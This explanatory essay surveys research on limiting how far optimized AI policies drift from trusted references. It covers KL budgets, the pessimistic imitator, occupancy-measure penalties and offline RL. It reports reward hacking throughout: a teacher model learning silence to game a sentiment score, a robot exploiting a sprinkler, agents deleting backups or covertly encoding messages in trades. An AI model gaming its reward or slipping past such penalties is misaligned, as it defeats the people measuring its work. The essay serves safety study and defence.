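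More training data barely helps. It makes the next unprecedented event take longer to describe, but only slightly, because there are always more simple events to come. For instance, the agent's clock reaching its next power of ten is always unprecedented, and a program can specify it with little more than the exponent. Going from a million time steps to a trillion doubles the exponent, which adds only about one bit, or 0.7 nats, to the bound. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, though that event may be very far off. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

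### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in a real language model by training an agent to play a teacher in conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and served as the teacher's reference policy. A sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode ended after 256 tokens.

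A constant penalty per token didn't work well. Once the agent found a strategy with a high reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. The researchers therefore gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole episode. At each token, the network chose what share of the remaining budget to use, and the software mixed the network's preferred distribution with Mixtral's so that the KL divergence matched that share. They analyzed three agents with a budget of 10 nats and three with 20, after discarding a fourth 10-nat agent that had learned little.

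The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. These agents also switched from double to single spacing, which fit more student replies into the episode. The 10-nat agents couldn't guarantee silence, but they used almost their whole budget to make it more likely. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it usually preferred the teacher that had stayed closer to Mixtral.

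| Comparison | Less optimized teacher judged better | Less optimized teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Staying silent adds little total divergence from Mixtral because most of it comes at the start. After a few blank turns, Mixtral itself predicts more blank turns, so continuing the pattern adds very little.

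This also explains what happened when the researchers doubled the episode to 512 tokens without changing the total KL budget. The 10-nat agents left about the same share of their turns empty, and the 20-nat agents left more empty, so the teacher did not behave more like Mixtral even though the average KL per token halved. The extra tokens came after the switch to silence, when continuing added almost no KL. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think about total KL instead of KL per token.

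They also argue that the agents had moved further from human behavior than their KL budgets suggest. A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something the reference does only once in about 22,000 (e¹⁰) attempts. They doubt that a teacher would repeatedly say nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they're right, the agent's KL from the process that produced the training text exceeds 10 nats, even though its KL from Mixtral doesn't.

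This is a guess about the training text, and the figure of 22,000 applies only to an agent that is always silent. If an agent fell silent in half its episodes, that alone would imply a KL above 10 nats only if fewer than about one in two billion real conversations fell silent in the same way. For an agent that was always silent and a KL of 20 nats, the threshold would be one in 485 million.

The experiment supports part of the theory: reinforcement learning found a simple, unhelpful behavior, silence, that stayed close to Mixtral. But as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing plans are simple because they maximize reward, since silence is simple whether or not it maximizes reward. Mixtral also learned from text in general, not from a trusted teacher. A tendency to continue repetitive patterns could explain the result even if unprecedented events played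 no role.

### Why total variation does worse

Limiting TV instead of KL would be less safe, even if the reference were a perfect copy of the people. Cohen and colleagues prove that when an agent maximizes its proxy reward under a TV limit, only reward-optimal actions gain probability. If any other action gained probability, the agent could move a little of that gain to an optimal action and raise its expected reward without increasing TV, so its policy couldn't have been the best one available.

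If the harmful action in the running example has the highest proxy reward, a TV limit of 0.01 lets its probability rise to about 1%, and all of the permitted change goes to that action rather than to a merely good alternative. The TV limit allows this even if the people would never take the action, in which case a finite KL limit would rule it out.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference, the pessimistic imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) introduced in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It works in four steps:

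1. Rank all models of the people by their current weight, given the data.
2. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. Use the leftover probability to ask a person what to do.

Suppose an email assistant has two equally plausible models of its owner:

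| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Ordinary average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Archive | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.345 | 0.30 |
| Delete the inbox | 0 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Ask the owner | – | – | – | 0.10 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would leave deletion possible, and an optimizer could then make it likely. The pessimistic imitator rules deletion out because one plausible model assigns zero probability to the owner doing it.

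If the true model of the people is among those kept, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. KL(new‖reference) can only rise when the reference probabilities fall, so

KL(new‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(new‖people)

Any policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the people. The inequality holds for each action, so the lack of a triangle inequality no longer matters, and the same reasoning works for chi-squared and ratio caps. To be 99% sure that the true model is never discarded, a developer must set α below a hundredth of that model's starting weight. If the weight is one in a million, α must be below 10⁻⁸.

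The slogan changes from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The new version also excludes useful plans that people might never think of, and Cohen and colleagues expect the method to allow only somewhat better than human performance.

The agent must also be able to stop and ask. In the email example, the pessimistic probabilities of the three actions add up to 0.9, so a policy that always chose one of these actions would use at least −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, per decision. It would use up a budget of 10 nats within about 95 decisions.

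### How often it has to ask

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that, over an unlimited run, the sum of the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking for help is finite, so questions become rare. They illustrate this with a simulated travel agency in which the imitator chooses restaurants for three clients. Each choice sets four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and a client quits if there is strong evidence that the choices no longer match their tastes. With about half a million possible models and α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 time steps, on average over 20 runs, and no client quit.

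The theorem gives a much weaker guarantee about the number of questions. If all the models in this example start with equal weight, its limit on the sum of cubes is about 10⁵⁰. In the worst case, the limit grows with the fourth power of one over the true model's starting weight.

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's 2021 forum post presenting the method, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case where frequent questions are unavoidable. Suppose there are 1,000 equally plausible models, and each wrong one disagrees with the truth on a single decision, a different one for each. Each question then eliminates only one wrong model, so the imitator has to ask about 1,000 times. The twins in the 2024 proof are similar, since each agrees with the people until its own event happens.

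Cohen conceded that the proved bound is even worse than this, but considered the case unrealistic because, in practice, many wrong models should fail early, so each question would eliminate a large share of them. Another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, sketched a method for people who always act predictably, in which the number of questions depends mainly on the ratio of the total weight of dangerous models to the weight of the true one. Christiano accepted the sketch but thought this ratio could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. The number of questions therefore depends on how much simpler a dangerous model can be than an accurate model of a person, and none of them had a way to measure that.

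The safety guarantee also assumes that the true model of the people is among the hypotheses and that developers can estimate its starting weight well enough to set α. No real model of a person is exactly right. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda think a close approximation would plausibly be enough, but they don't prove it.

### Later versions of the idea

The 2024 paper leaves a practical version of the pessimistic imitator as an open problem. It suggests that an ensemble of trained models might approximate the set of plausible models, but expresses reluctance to rely on this where catastrophe is possible, because the models in the ensemble might all miss the same possibility. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) applies a similar threshold to theories of how the world works and uses the plausible theories to bound the probability that an action causes harm.

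*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the KL limit and instead makes the agent itself wary of new situations. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses include worlds where the reward falls to a large negative number, −L. In familiar situations, experience has made such a fall seem unlikely. In an unprecedented one, the agent can't rule out a hypothesis in which the reward falls to −L and stays there. This kind of hypothesis weakened the KL limit, but here it makes the agent cautious. When the agent's expected reward is −1 or lower, a trusted mentor takes over. With L = 999 and rewards otherwise near 1, a 0.2% chance of a permanent fall is enough to trigger the handover.

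The agent also hands control to a mentor for random stretches, to learn from it. The probability that a stretch begins is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. They also prove that its own optimizing never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has caused it. Nobody can run this agent either, because it is a variant of AIXI, an idealized learner that would need unlimited computation.

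*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that does run on current models. It combines k models on the assumption that at least s of them are safe, and nobody has to identify which. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and averages the s lowest probabilities that the models give that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to this average divided by the average over all k models. After R rejections it gives no answer. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, so the method works like a ratio cap measured from those models.

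Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling with three sources of images, one of which secretly encoded a credit card number in each picture. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one. It gave no answer to 37% of prompts when R was 1 and answered all of them when R was 4. But the two safe sources were the same model, so they agreed perfectly. Kalai and colleagues warn that separately trained language models may overlap very little, and that the overlap can shrink exponentially as answers get longer. For long free-form answers, the method might almost never produce an output, even if every model were safe.

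## Comparing the situations reached instead of the actions chosen

Every limit so far compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same action or output. In a task with many steps, the outcome can change completely after a small change in those probabilities, or not at all after a large one. Some researchers therefore compare how often each policy reaches each situation.

### A car near a cliff

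Suppose a self-driving car makes up to 200 steering decisions on a trip. Under the trusted policy, each decision has a 0.01% chance of taking the car off the road, which ends the trip in a crash. A new policy raises this chance to 1%. KL(new‖trusted) at each decision is 0.01 ln 100 + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.9999), or 0.036 nats. Trips under the new policy last 87 decisions on average, so the total KL for a trip is about 3.1 nats. The chance of a crash during a trip, however, rises from 2% to 87%.

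Now suppose the trusted policy also chooses at random between two equivalent brake settings. A different new policy steers the same way but uses one of these settings 70% of the time. The car goes exactly where it would have gone before, yet the KL divergence is much larger.

| Measure | Leaves the road more often | Prefers one brake setting |
|---|---|---|
| Action KL per step, nats | 0.036 | 0.082 |
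| Action KL over a trip, nats | 3.1 | 16 |
| Chance of a crash | 87% | 2% |
| Share of the 200 steps spent off the road | 57% | 1% |
| Chi-squared between situations reached | 32 | 0 |

The last two rows assume that once a car leaves the road, it stays off for the rest of the 200 steps. A limit of 5 nats per trip would allow the policy that crashes and forbid the harmless one.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, use the example of a similar car to argue for comparing situations. They also describe a simulated robot that waters tomatoes. Its proxy reward is high when it stands at a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. Measured by action KL, the policy that exploits the sprinkler is closer than the desired policy to a safe but mediocre one. Comparing situations reverses the order, because the robot spends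 most of its time watering under both the safe and the desired policy.

### The occupancy measure

The occupancy measure of a policy is

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × average of Σₜ γᵗ · 1[situation s and action a at step t]

The bracketed term is 1 if the policy is in situation s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. The factor 1 − γ makes all the values add up to 1, so the occupancy measure is a probability distribution, and TV, KL and chi-squared apply to it.

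A policy's average reward per step is Σ μ(s, a)R(s, a), so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the averages of two policies can't differ by more than the TV between their occupancy measures. This holds for every reward function, including the true one, which nobody has written down. But the bound grows with the range of rewards. If the worst situation does a million points of damage, a TV of 0.01 still allows 10,000 extra points of damage per step.

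### A guarantee for imperfect proxies

The later version of the paper, *Correlated Proxies*, defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates positively with the true reward over the situations the reference policy reaches and the actions it takes there. If that correlation is r, the proxy is called r-correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

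In one of the paper's simulations, the proxy is the average speed of all cars near a highway on-ramp, and the true goal is short commutes. In ordinary human driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But if a car parks on the ramp, the average speed can rise because highway traffic moves faster, while the cars stuck behind the parked one never arrive. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so a correlation measured on their driving doesn't reveal the problem.

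The main theorem limits the damage. Let ΔT be the new policy's gain in average true reward over the reference, in standard deviations of the true reward under the reference. Let ΔP be the same for the proxy, and χ² the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. Then

ΔT ≥ (1/r) · [ΔP − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

The proof is short:

1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference. Call them P and T.
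2. The proxy's error, P − rT, then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the reference.
3. Moving to a new policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most the square root of χ² times that quantity's variance. The average error is therefore at most √((1 − r²)χ²).
4. Subtracting this from ΔP gives a lower limit on rΔT, and dividing by r gives the theorem.

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the subtracted term is 0.6. A proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations therefore guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but a proxy gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any true gain. In the driving example, χ² is 32, so the proxy would have to rise by more than 3.4 standard deviations for the theorem to rule out reward hacking.

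Despite the factor 1/r, the largest gain the theorem can guarantee is smaller for worse proxies. ΔP can never exceed √χ², so that gain is √χ² · (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, which is 0.5√χ² at r = 0.8 and about 0.15√χ² at r = 0.3.

The theorem suggests training a policy to maximize its proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. The theorem applies only to policies that stay within the reference's support, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find an improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed an environment where some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. In these environments, the penalized objective favors staying with the reference.

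### Why action penalties have no such guarantee

They also proved that penalties on actions can fail. The result covers any penalty that is an increasing function of an f-divergence between action probabilities, averaged over the steps of a run. For each such penalty, there is an environment with an r-correlated proxy where a policy can raise the penalized objective while earning less true reward than the reference policy.

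In the proof, the policy can move from a good situation to a bad one that the proxy wrongly prefers, but it can't move back. Suppose γ = 0.999 and the reference leaves the good situation with probability 0.001 per step. If a new policy doubles this probability, its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.0004 nats per step while it remains in the good situation. Yet the share of time spent in the good situation rather than the bad one falls from a half to a third. As γ approaches 1, the divergence per step goes to zero, but the shift in how time is divided doesn't.

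This argument depends on averaging over steps. The total KL over the run doesn't shrink to zero in the same way, and the KL between occupancy measures can never exceed it. In the driving example, the total is 3.1 nats and the KL between the situations reached is 1.9. A strict limit on total KL would therefore also protect against the crash, but it would count every harmless change, such as the 16 nats for the brake setting, whereas a limit on the occupancy measure can allow these changes without allowing the crash.

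### Estimating the divergence

Nobody can calculate the occupancy measure of a complex policy directly. Laidlaw and colleagues instead train a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the new policy's situations and actions from the reference's. With equal amounts of data from both policies, a perfect discriminator's output d(s, a) is the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats these steps:

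1. Run both policies and record the situations and actions.
2. Train the discriminator on the two sets of records.
3. Estimate χ² by averaging exp(d) − 1 over the new policy's records.
4. Subtract a penalty proportional to exp(d)/√χ² from the proxy reward at each step.
5. Update the policy with PPO.

The exponential makes the estimates unstable, so ORPO caps the penalty at any one step and discards the top and bottom 1% of values when it estimates χ². Without the cap, training failed with numerical errors. These fixes matter for rare harms, because a large enough reward can outweigh a capped penalty. The discriminator also needs examples, and a situation that occurs in one step in 100,000 would appear about once in the largest batch used in the simulations and usually not at all in the smallest, which had 3,000 steps.

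### Five tests

Laidlaw and colleagues tested ORPO on the highway on-ramp, the tomato robot and three other tasks. In the first of these three, the policy set lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, and the proxy left out their political consequences. In the second, the policy gave insulin to a simulated diabetes patient, and the proxy gave more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patient's health. The third was RLHF on a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, with a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward.

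They compared KL and chi-squared penalties on actions with the same penalties on occupancy measures. The occupancy penalties came in two versions, one for situations and actions together and one for situations only. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Training | Traffic, thousands | Pandemic | Glucose, thousands | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
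| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Situation-only KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – |
| Situation-only chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – |
| Situation-action KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
| Situation-action chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |
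| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

The glucose task supports the theory best. Action penalties prevented the disaster but didn't improve on the reference, while the situation-action chi-squared penalty achieved 86% of the gain from training on the true reward. Nearly all of that improvement came from comparing occupancy measures, since doing so with KL worked almost as well as with chi-squared. The tomato robot also needed chi-squared, which heavily penalizes situations the reference rarely reaches. It scored 9.17 with situation-action chi-squared, about 7 with the KL penalties on occupancy measures and 6.33 with action KL.

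Leaving out the action helped in the pandemic task, but on the traffic task the situation-only chi-squared penalty did worse than both action penalties and hardly better than the reference. Situation-only KL had a good median there, but its results varied enormously between runs. The situation-only penalties may have failed on traffic because their guarantee requires rewards that don't depend on the action, and the traffic reward includes a term for acceleration.

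For the language model, the gap between KL and chi-squared was 0.13, smaller than the spread of 0.27 across the KL runs, but chi-squared was more consistent. When GPT-4o mini compared answers with the reference model's, the chi-squared models won 52% to 54% of the time in all five runs. One of the KL models had hacked its reward and won only 12%.

These results use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer normally can't measure. They depend heavily on that choice. On the glucose task, the situation-action chi-squared penalty scored −93.3 at a quarter of the best strength and −113.3 at five times the best strength, both worse than the reference. In theory, a very strong penalty should keep the policy near the reference, so the poor score at the higher strength probably comes from errors in training or in the estimated ratios.

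Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding distance from a policy known to hack, for cases where no safe policy is available. This worked in their experiments, but it doesn't protect against a different hack.

### Chatbots and agents

When a chatbot gives a single reply, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancy measures. The model doesn't influence which prompt it receives, so each prompt has the same probability under both policies, and that probability cancels out of the ratio of the two occupancy measures. Any f-divergence between occupancy measures then equals the divergence between replies, averaged over prompts. For KL, the equality also holds token by token, because only one sequence of tokens can produce a given text.

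Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of measure to give different results once developers train language models on long conversations and tool use. An agent's actions affect what it encounters next, and many different commands can leave a computer in the same condition. But whether the measures differ depends on what developers record as the situation. If they record the full transcript, including every tool's output, only one sequence of events can lead to each situation. The probabilities of the tool outputs then cancel, and occupancy KL again equals the discounted total of the action KLs. To benefit from the occupancy measure, developers would have to record a summary of the outcome, such as which files exist and who has access to them.

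### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask what the true reward could be if all we know is its correlation with the proxy. They train the policy against the worst possibility, which has an exact formula. In the notation above, with the true reward again in standard deviations, it gives

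ΔT ≥ rΔP − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − ΔP²)

Any policy with a proxy gain of ΔP must have a χ² of at least ΔP², so this bound penalizes only divergence beyond what the gain requires. With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and ΔP = 0.9, it guarantees a true gain of 0.46 standard deviations, up from 0.375. Outside the reference's support, the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward, which can be arbitrarily low.

Liu and colleagues also found a problem in the original ORPO code. On the traffic task, the discriminator's loss stayed near 1.4 throughout training. Random guessing gives a loss of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, so the discriminator had learned almost nothing about how the two policies differed. It is therefore hard to attribute the original traffic result to an accurate comparison of occupancy measures. The problem may not extend to every task, since Laidlaw and colleagues had found the discriminator's ratios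 close to correct on the glucose task.

With many more updates, the traffic loss fell below 0.2. The original ORPO policy spent 0.038% of its time in situations the reference never reached. Better discriminator training halved this share, and training against the worst case brought it to zero. The table shows the true rewards in the new experiments and the lower bound on ΔT for the worst-case method. These rewards aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

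| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose, thousands | Language model | Tomato robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 15.97 | 5.96 |
| ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 16.51 | 9.10 |
| Worst-case method | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 16.32 | 8.24 |
| Lower bound on ΔT, standard deviations | −268 | −63 | −1.7 | −0.1 | −1.4 |

The worst-case method beat the reference on all five tasks, while ORPO did worse than the reference on the pandemic task. A bound can rule out reward hacking only if it is above zero, and none of these bounds is, so the evidence that the method works is experimental.

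The method also requires a value for r. Liu and colleagues tried nine values on the traffic task, and seven produced a policy worse than the reference. They chose the value with the best worst-case score, which can be calculated without knowing the true reward. They also suggest estimating r from a sample of situations that people have scored. With 100 scored examples and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.63.

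Sometimes no penalty strength works. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares a safe policy, a hacking policy and the desired policy, trained on the true reward, in several small grid environments. In many cases, no strength would rank the desired policy highest. Suppose the desired policy gains 2 points of proxy reward with a divergence of 1, and the hack gains 10 points with a divergence of 3. The strength must be below 2 for the desired policy to beat the safe one, and above 4 for it to beat the hack. The comparison covers only three policies per environment, so another policy might still achieve a smaller, acceptable improvement.

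### What the measure permits

Like a ratio cap, an occupancy penalty can allow a policy to do more of the harm that the reference already does. If the reference spends 1% of its time misleading users, a policy with a χ² of 1 can spend 11% of its time doing so. The theorem also concerns average reward, so its guarantee can hold even when a policy causes a rare disaster, if the policy does enough good the rest of the time.

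Harm missing from the recorded situation doesn't add to the divergence. For example, a record of an agent's files and test results wouldn't show whether the agent had sent copies of the files to a stranger. Recording actions helps only if the record distinguishes a harmful upload from a routine one. The theorem has the same limitation, because it assumes that the true reward depends only on the recorded situation and action.

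The occupancy measure also ignores the order of events unless the recorded situation includes some history. The trading agent that spells out a computer program in its trades could buy and sell as often as the reference and reach the same account balances equally often. It would then have the same occupancy measure as the reference.

Discounting hides harm that starts late. With γ = 0.99, the value used in all four of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulated environments, everything after step 500 makes up only 0.7% of the occupancy measure. An agent that behaved exactly like the reference for 500 steps and then did something entirely different would have a TV of at most 0.007.

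## Conservative offline reinforcement learning and closeness to recorded data

ORPO estimates its penalty by running both the new policy and the reference. A hospital or factory often can't allow that, because a policy could do damage while it is still learning. Offline reinforcement learning instead trains a policy entirely from a fixed log of situations, actions, rewards and next situations, and nobody runs the policy until training ends. The reference is the behavior policy, meaning the people or programs that produced the log. The log records which actions the behavior policy took, but usually nobody knows how likely it was to take each one.

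### Why untried actions look best

Most offline methods learn a value estimate Q(s, a), the total discounted reward expected from taking action a in situation s and acting well afterwards. For every logged step, training moves the estimate toward a target:

Q(s, a) → r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the logged reward and s′ is the next situation. The maximum covers every action a′, including those that nobody took in s′. For these, Q is a neural network's estimate, and nothing in the log corrects it. Even if the estimates are right on average, the maximum picks the ones that are too high. If 100 untried actions are all worth 0 and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 2.5. The policy then chooses that action over a logged one worth 2. The inflated value enters the target for the previous step, so the error spreads backwards.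 With γ = 0.99, an error of 1 point at every step can add up to 100.

An agent that learns by acting would try the overrated action, get less reward than predicted and correct its estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed how much this correction matters. They trained two agents on a simulated hopping robot with the same algorithm and the same data, but only one of them chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial. Expert data didn't help either, because the agent soon moved to actions the expert never took. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, trained on expert data for a running robot and got negative returns alongside enormous predicted values, however many samples they used.

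Researchers have tried several ways of keeping the policy near the log. To compare them, suppose an agent frees disk space on a company's servers, and its reward is the amount of space freed. In one situation the log contains 1,000 decisions:

| Action | Times logged | Average logged reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: compress old log files | 900 | 1.0 |
| B: delete temporary files | 99 | 1.5 |
| C: delete old backups | 1 | 2.0 |
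| D: reformat a disk | 0 | – |

### Choosing among likely actions

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proposed batch-constrained Q-learning, or BCQ. In each situation, its simplest version takes the maximum only over actions that the log contains for that situation. It allows A, B and C, and picks C because of a single reward of 2. They proved that if an action always has the same result, the resulting policy does at least as well as the behavior policy from any logged situation. In that case, one try is enough to know what an action does. But if one deletion in a hundred destroys a backup that somebody needs, a single logged deletion will probably look harmless.

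In larger problems, the exact same situation rarely occurs twice, so BCQ needs a model of the data. For tasks with a finite list of actions, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, train a network G to imitate the log and allow an action only if

G(a|s) / (highest G in that situation) > τ

If G matches the log exactly, B has a ratio of 0.11 and C has a ratio of 0.0011. A threshold of 0.3 allows only A, 0.1 allows A and B, and 0.001 allows A, B and C.

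For continuous actions, BCQ draws n candidates from the imitator, adjusts each slightly and takes the one with the highest Q-value. Without the adjustment, this is best-of-n sampling, so no action can become more than n times as likely as it is under the imitator. With n = 10, the agent would delete backups about 1% of the time. The threshold version either forbids C or lets the policy choose it every time.

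### Penalizing distance from the log

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put many earlier methods into one framework, behavior regularized actor critic (BRAC). In each situation, the policy maximizes

average of Q(s, a) − α · D(new policy, behavior policy)

where D can be KL divergence or another measure. A designer can also subtract the penalty from the reward at every step when training Q. The policy then avoids situations in which it would later have to depart from the log.

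When the divergence is KL(new‖reference), the best policy for a single decision multiplies each action's logged probability by exp(Q/α), as in the earlier formula. At α = 0.1, C's 1-point advantage over A multiplies its probability relative to A by 22,000, and the agent deletes backups 59% of the time. As with any reference learned by imitation, a small error in the model can give action D a nonzero probability. If a network gives D a probability of 10⁻⁵ and Q wrongly assigns it a value of 3, the agent reformats the disk 99% of the time.

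A simpler penalty comes from Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, TD3+BC, adds behavior cloning, or imitation of the logged actions, to an existing algorithm called TD3. It trains a policy π that picks one action per situation to maximize the average over the log of

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the logged action. The weight λ is 2.5 divided by the average size of Q, so that the balance doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.

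This penalty measures the distance between two actions, such as two steering angles, not how often the log contains them. It is smallest at the average logged action, which nobody may have taken. If half the drivers in a log swerved left around an obstacle and half swerved right, the penalty favors driving straight into it. Only the value estimate can prevent this, and that estimate is a guess because no driver in the log drove straight.

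Fujimoto and Gu see no fundamental reason to prefer one divergence over another for reducing errors in Q. This is reasonable if the aim is a good average score, since any of them keeps the policy near actions for which Q is reliable. In the disk example, though, the choice of divergence determines how often the agent deletes backups.

### Requiring only support

All these penalties also discourage good changes. If the behavior policy acted almost at random, a policy close to it does too, even where it is clear from the log which actions work. Kumar, Fu and colleagues therefore proposed a support constraint in their method BEAR. The new policy must give zero probability to any action that the behavior policy takes with probability below ε, but may divide its probability among the other actions in any way. Moving entirely from A to B would add 2.3 nats of KL divergence, but a support constraint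 allows it without penalty. Setting ε to 0.01 excludes C, while setting it to 0.001 allows C.

BEAR can't compute this set directly, so it uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare small samples of actions from the two policies. For small samples, MMD depends more on which actions occur than on how often they occur. When Wu and colleagues ran BEAR with its recommended threshold, the policy almost never satisfied the constraint, and the weight on the penalty for violating it kept rising. BEAR was in effect applying a strong penalty, so its good results are weak evidence for support constraints.

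Later methods follow the idea more closely. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) bases its penalty on an estimate of how densely the log covers each action. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a fixed penalty outside the support and none inside it. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (2022) explains why one penalty strength rarely suits a whole log. In its maze example, the logged actions vary widely in an open room but hardly at all in a narrow hallway, so a policy should stick to them more closely in some places than others.

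### Lowering the value of unfamiliar actions

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, changes the value estimates instead of restricting the policy. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add this term to the quantity that training minimizes:

α · (average Q under the new policy − average Q under the log)

The term pushes down the values of actions the new policy favors and pushes up the values of logged actions. For a single decision, setting the slope of the whole training loss to zero gives

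Q(a) = average logged reward of a − α · (p(a)/q(a) − 1)

where p is the new policy and q the behavior policy. Averaging over the new policy's actions turns the deduction into α times the chi-squared divergence, the same measure that chi-squared preference optimization adds to DPO. In longer tasks, the deductions for later situations add up too.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues proved that CQL's estimate of a policy's value is at most its true value if α is large enough. The required α grows with the largest possible reward or loss and shrinks as the log gets longer. In the disk example with α = 0.1, CQL estimates the value of always choosing A at 0.99, always choosing B at 0.59 and always choosing C at −98. The best policy under this penalty mixes the three and deletes backups 0.6% of the time.

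The guarantee covers only the policy's average value, so CQL can still overestimate an action that is less frequent under the new policy than in the log. The proof also doesn't cover deep networks in general, but tests on three datasets for the hopping robot agreed with it. CQL's predictions were 7 to 43 points too low, while BEAR's were 4 to 1,399 points too high. Taking the lowest estimate from 20 networks, another common precaution, gave predictions at least 2,470 points too high.

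CQL makes a conservative estimate of how well an action will turn out, whereas the pessimistic imitator described earlier makes a conservative estimate of how likely a person is to take that action.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB, uses the number of times an action appears in the log. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, assume that developers know the behavior policy, which they call the baseline. The algorithm works as follows in each situation:

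1. Choose a threshold N and find every action with fewer than N logged examples.
2. Give each of those actions exactly its baseline probability.
3. Give all the remaining probability to the best-looking action among the others.

Suppose the baseline takes C and D with probability 0.05% each. With N = 10, SPIBB leaves both at 0.05% and gives the other 99.9% to B. A looser variant may lower the probability of a rarely logged action but never raise it. Both variants therefore cap the ratio at 1 for rarely logged actions and set no cap for frequently logged ones.

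The table compares the resulting policies, assuming an exact model of the log.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| BCQ, τ = 0.1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| BCQ, best of 10 samples | 35% | 64% | 1.0% | 0 |
| BRAC with KL, α = 0.1 | 2% | 39% | 59% | 0 |
| Support constraint, ε = 0.01 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
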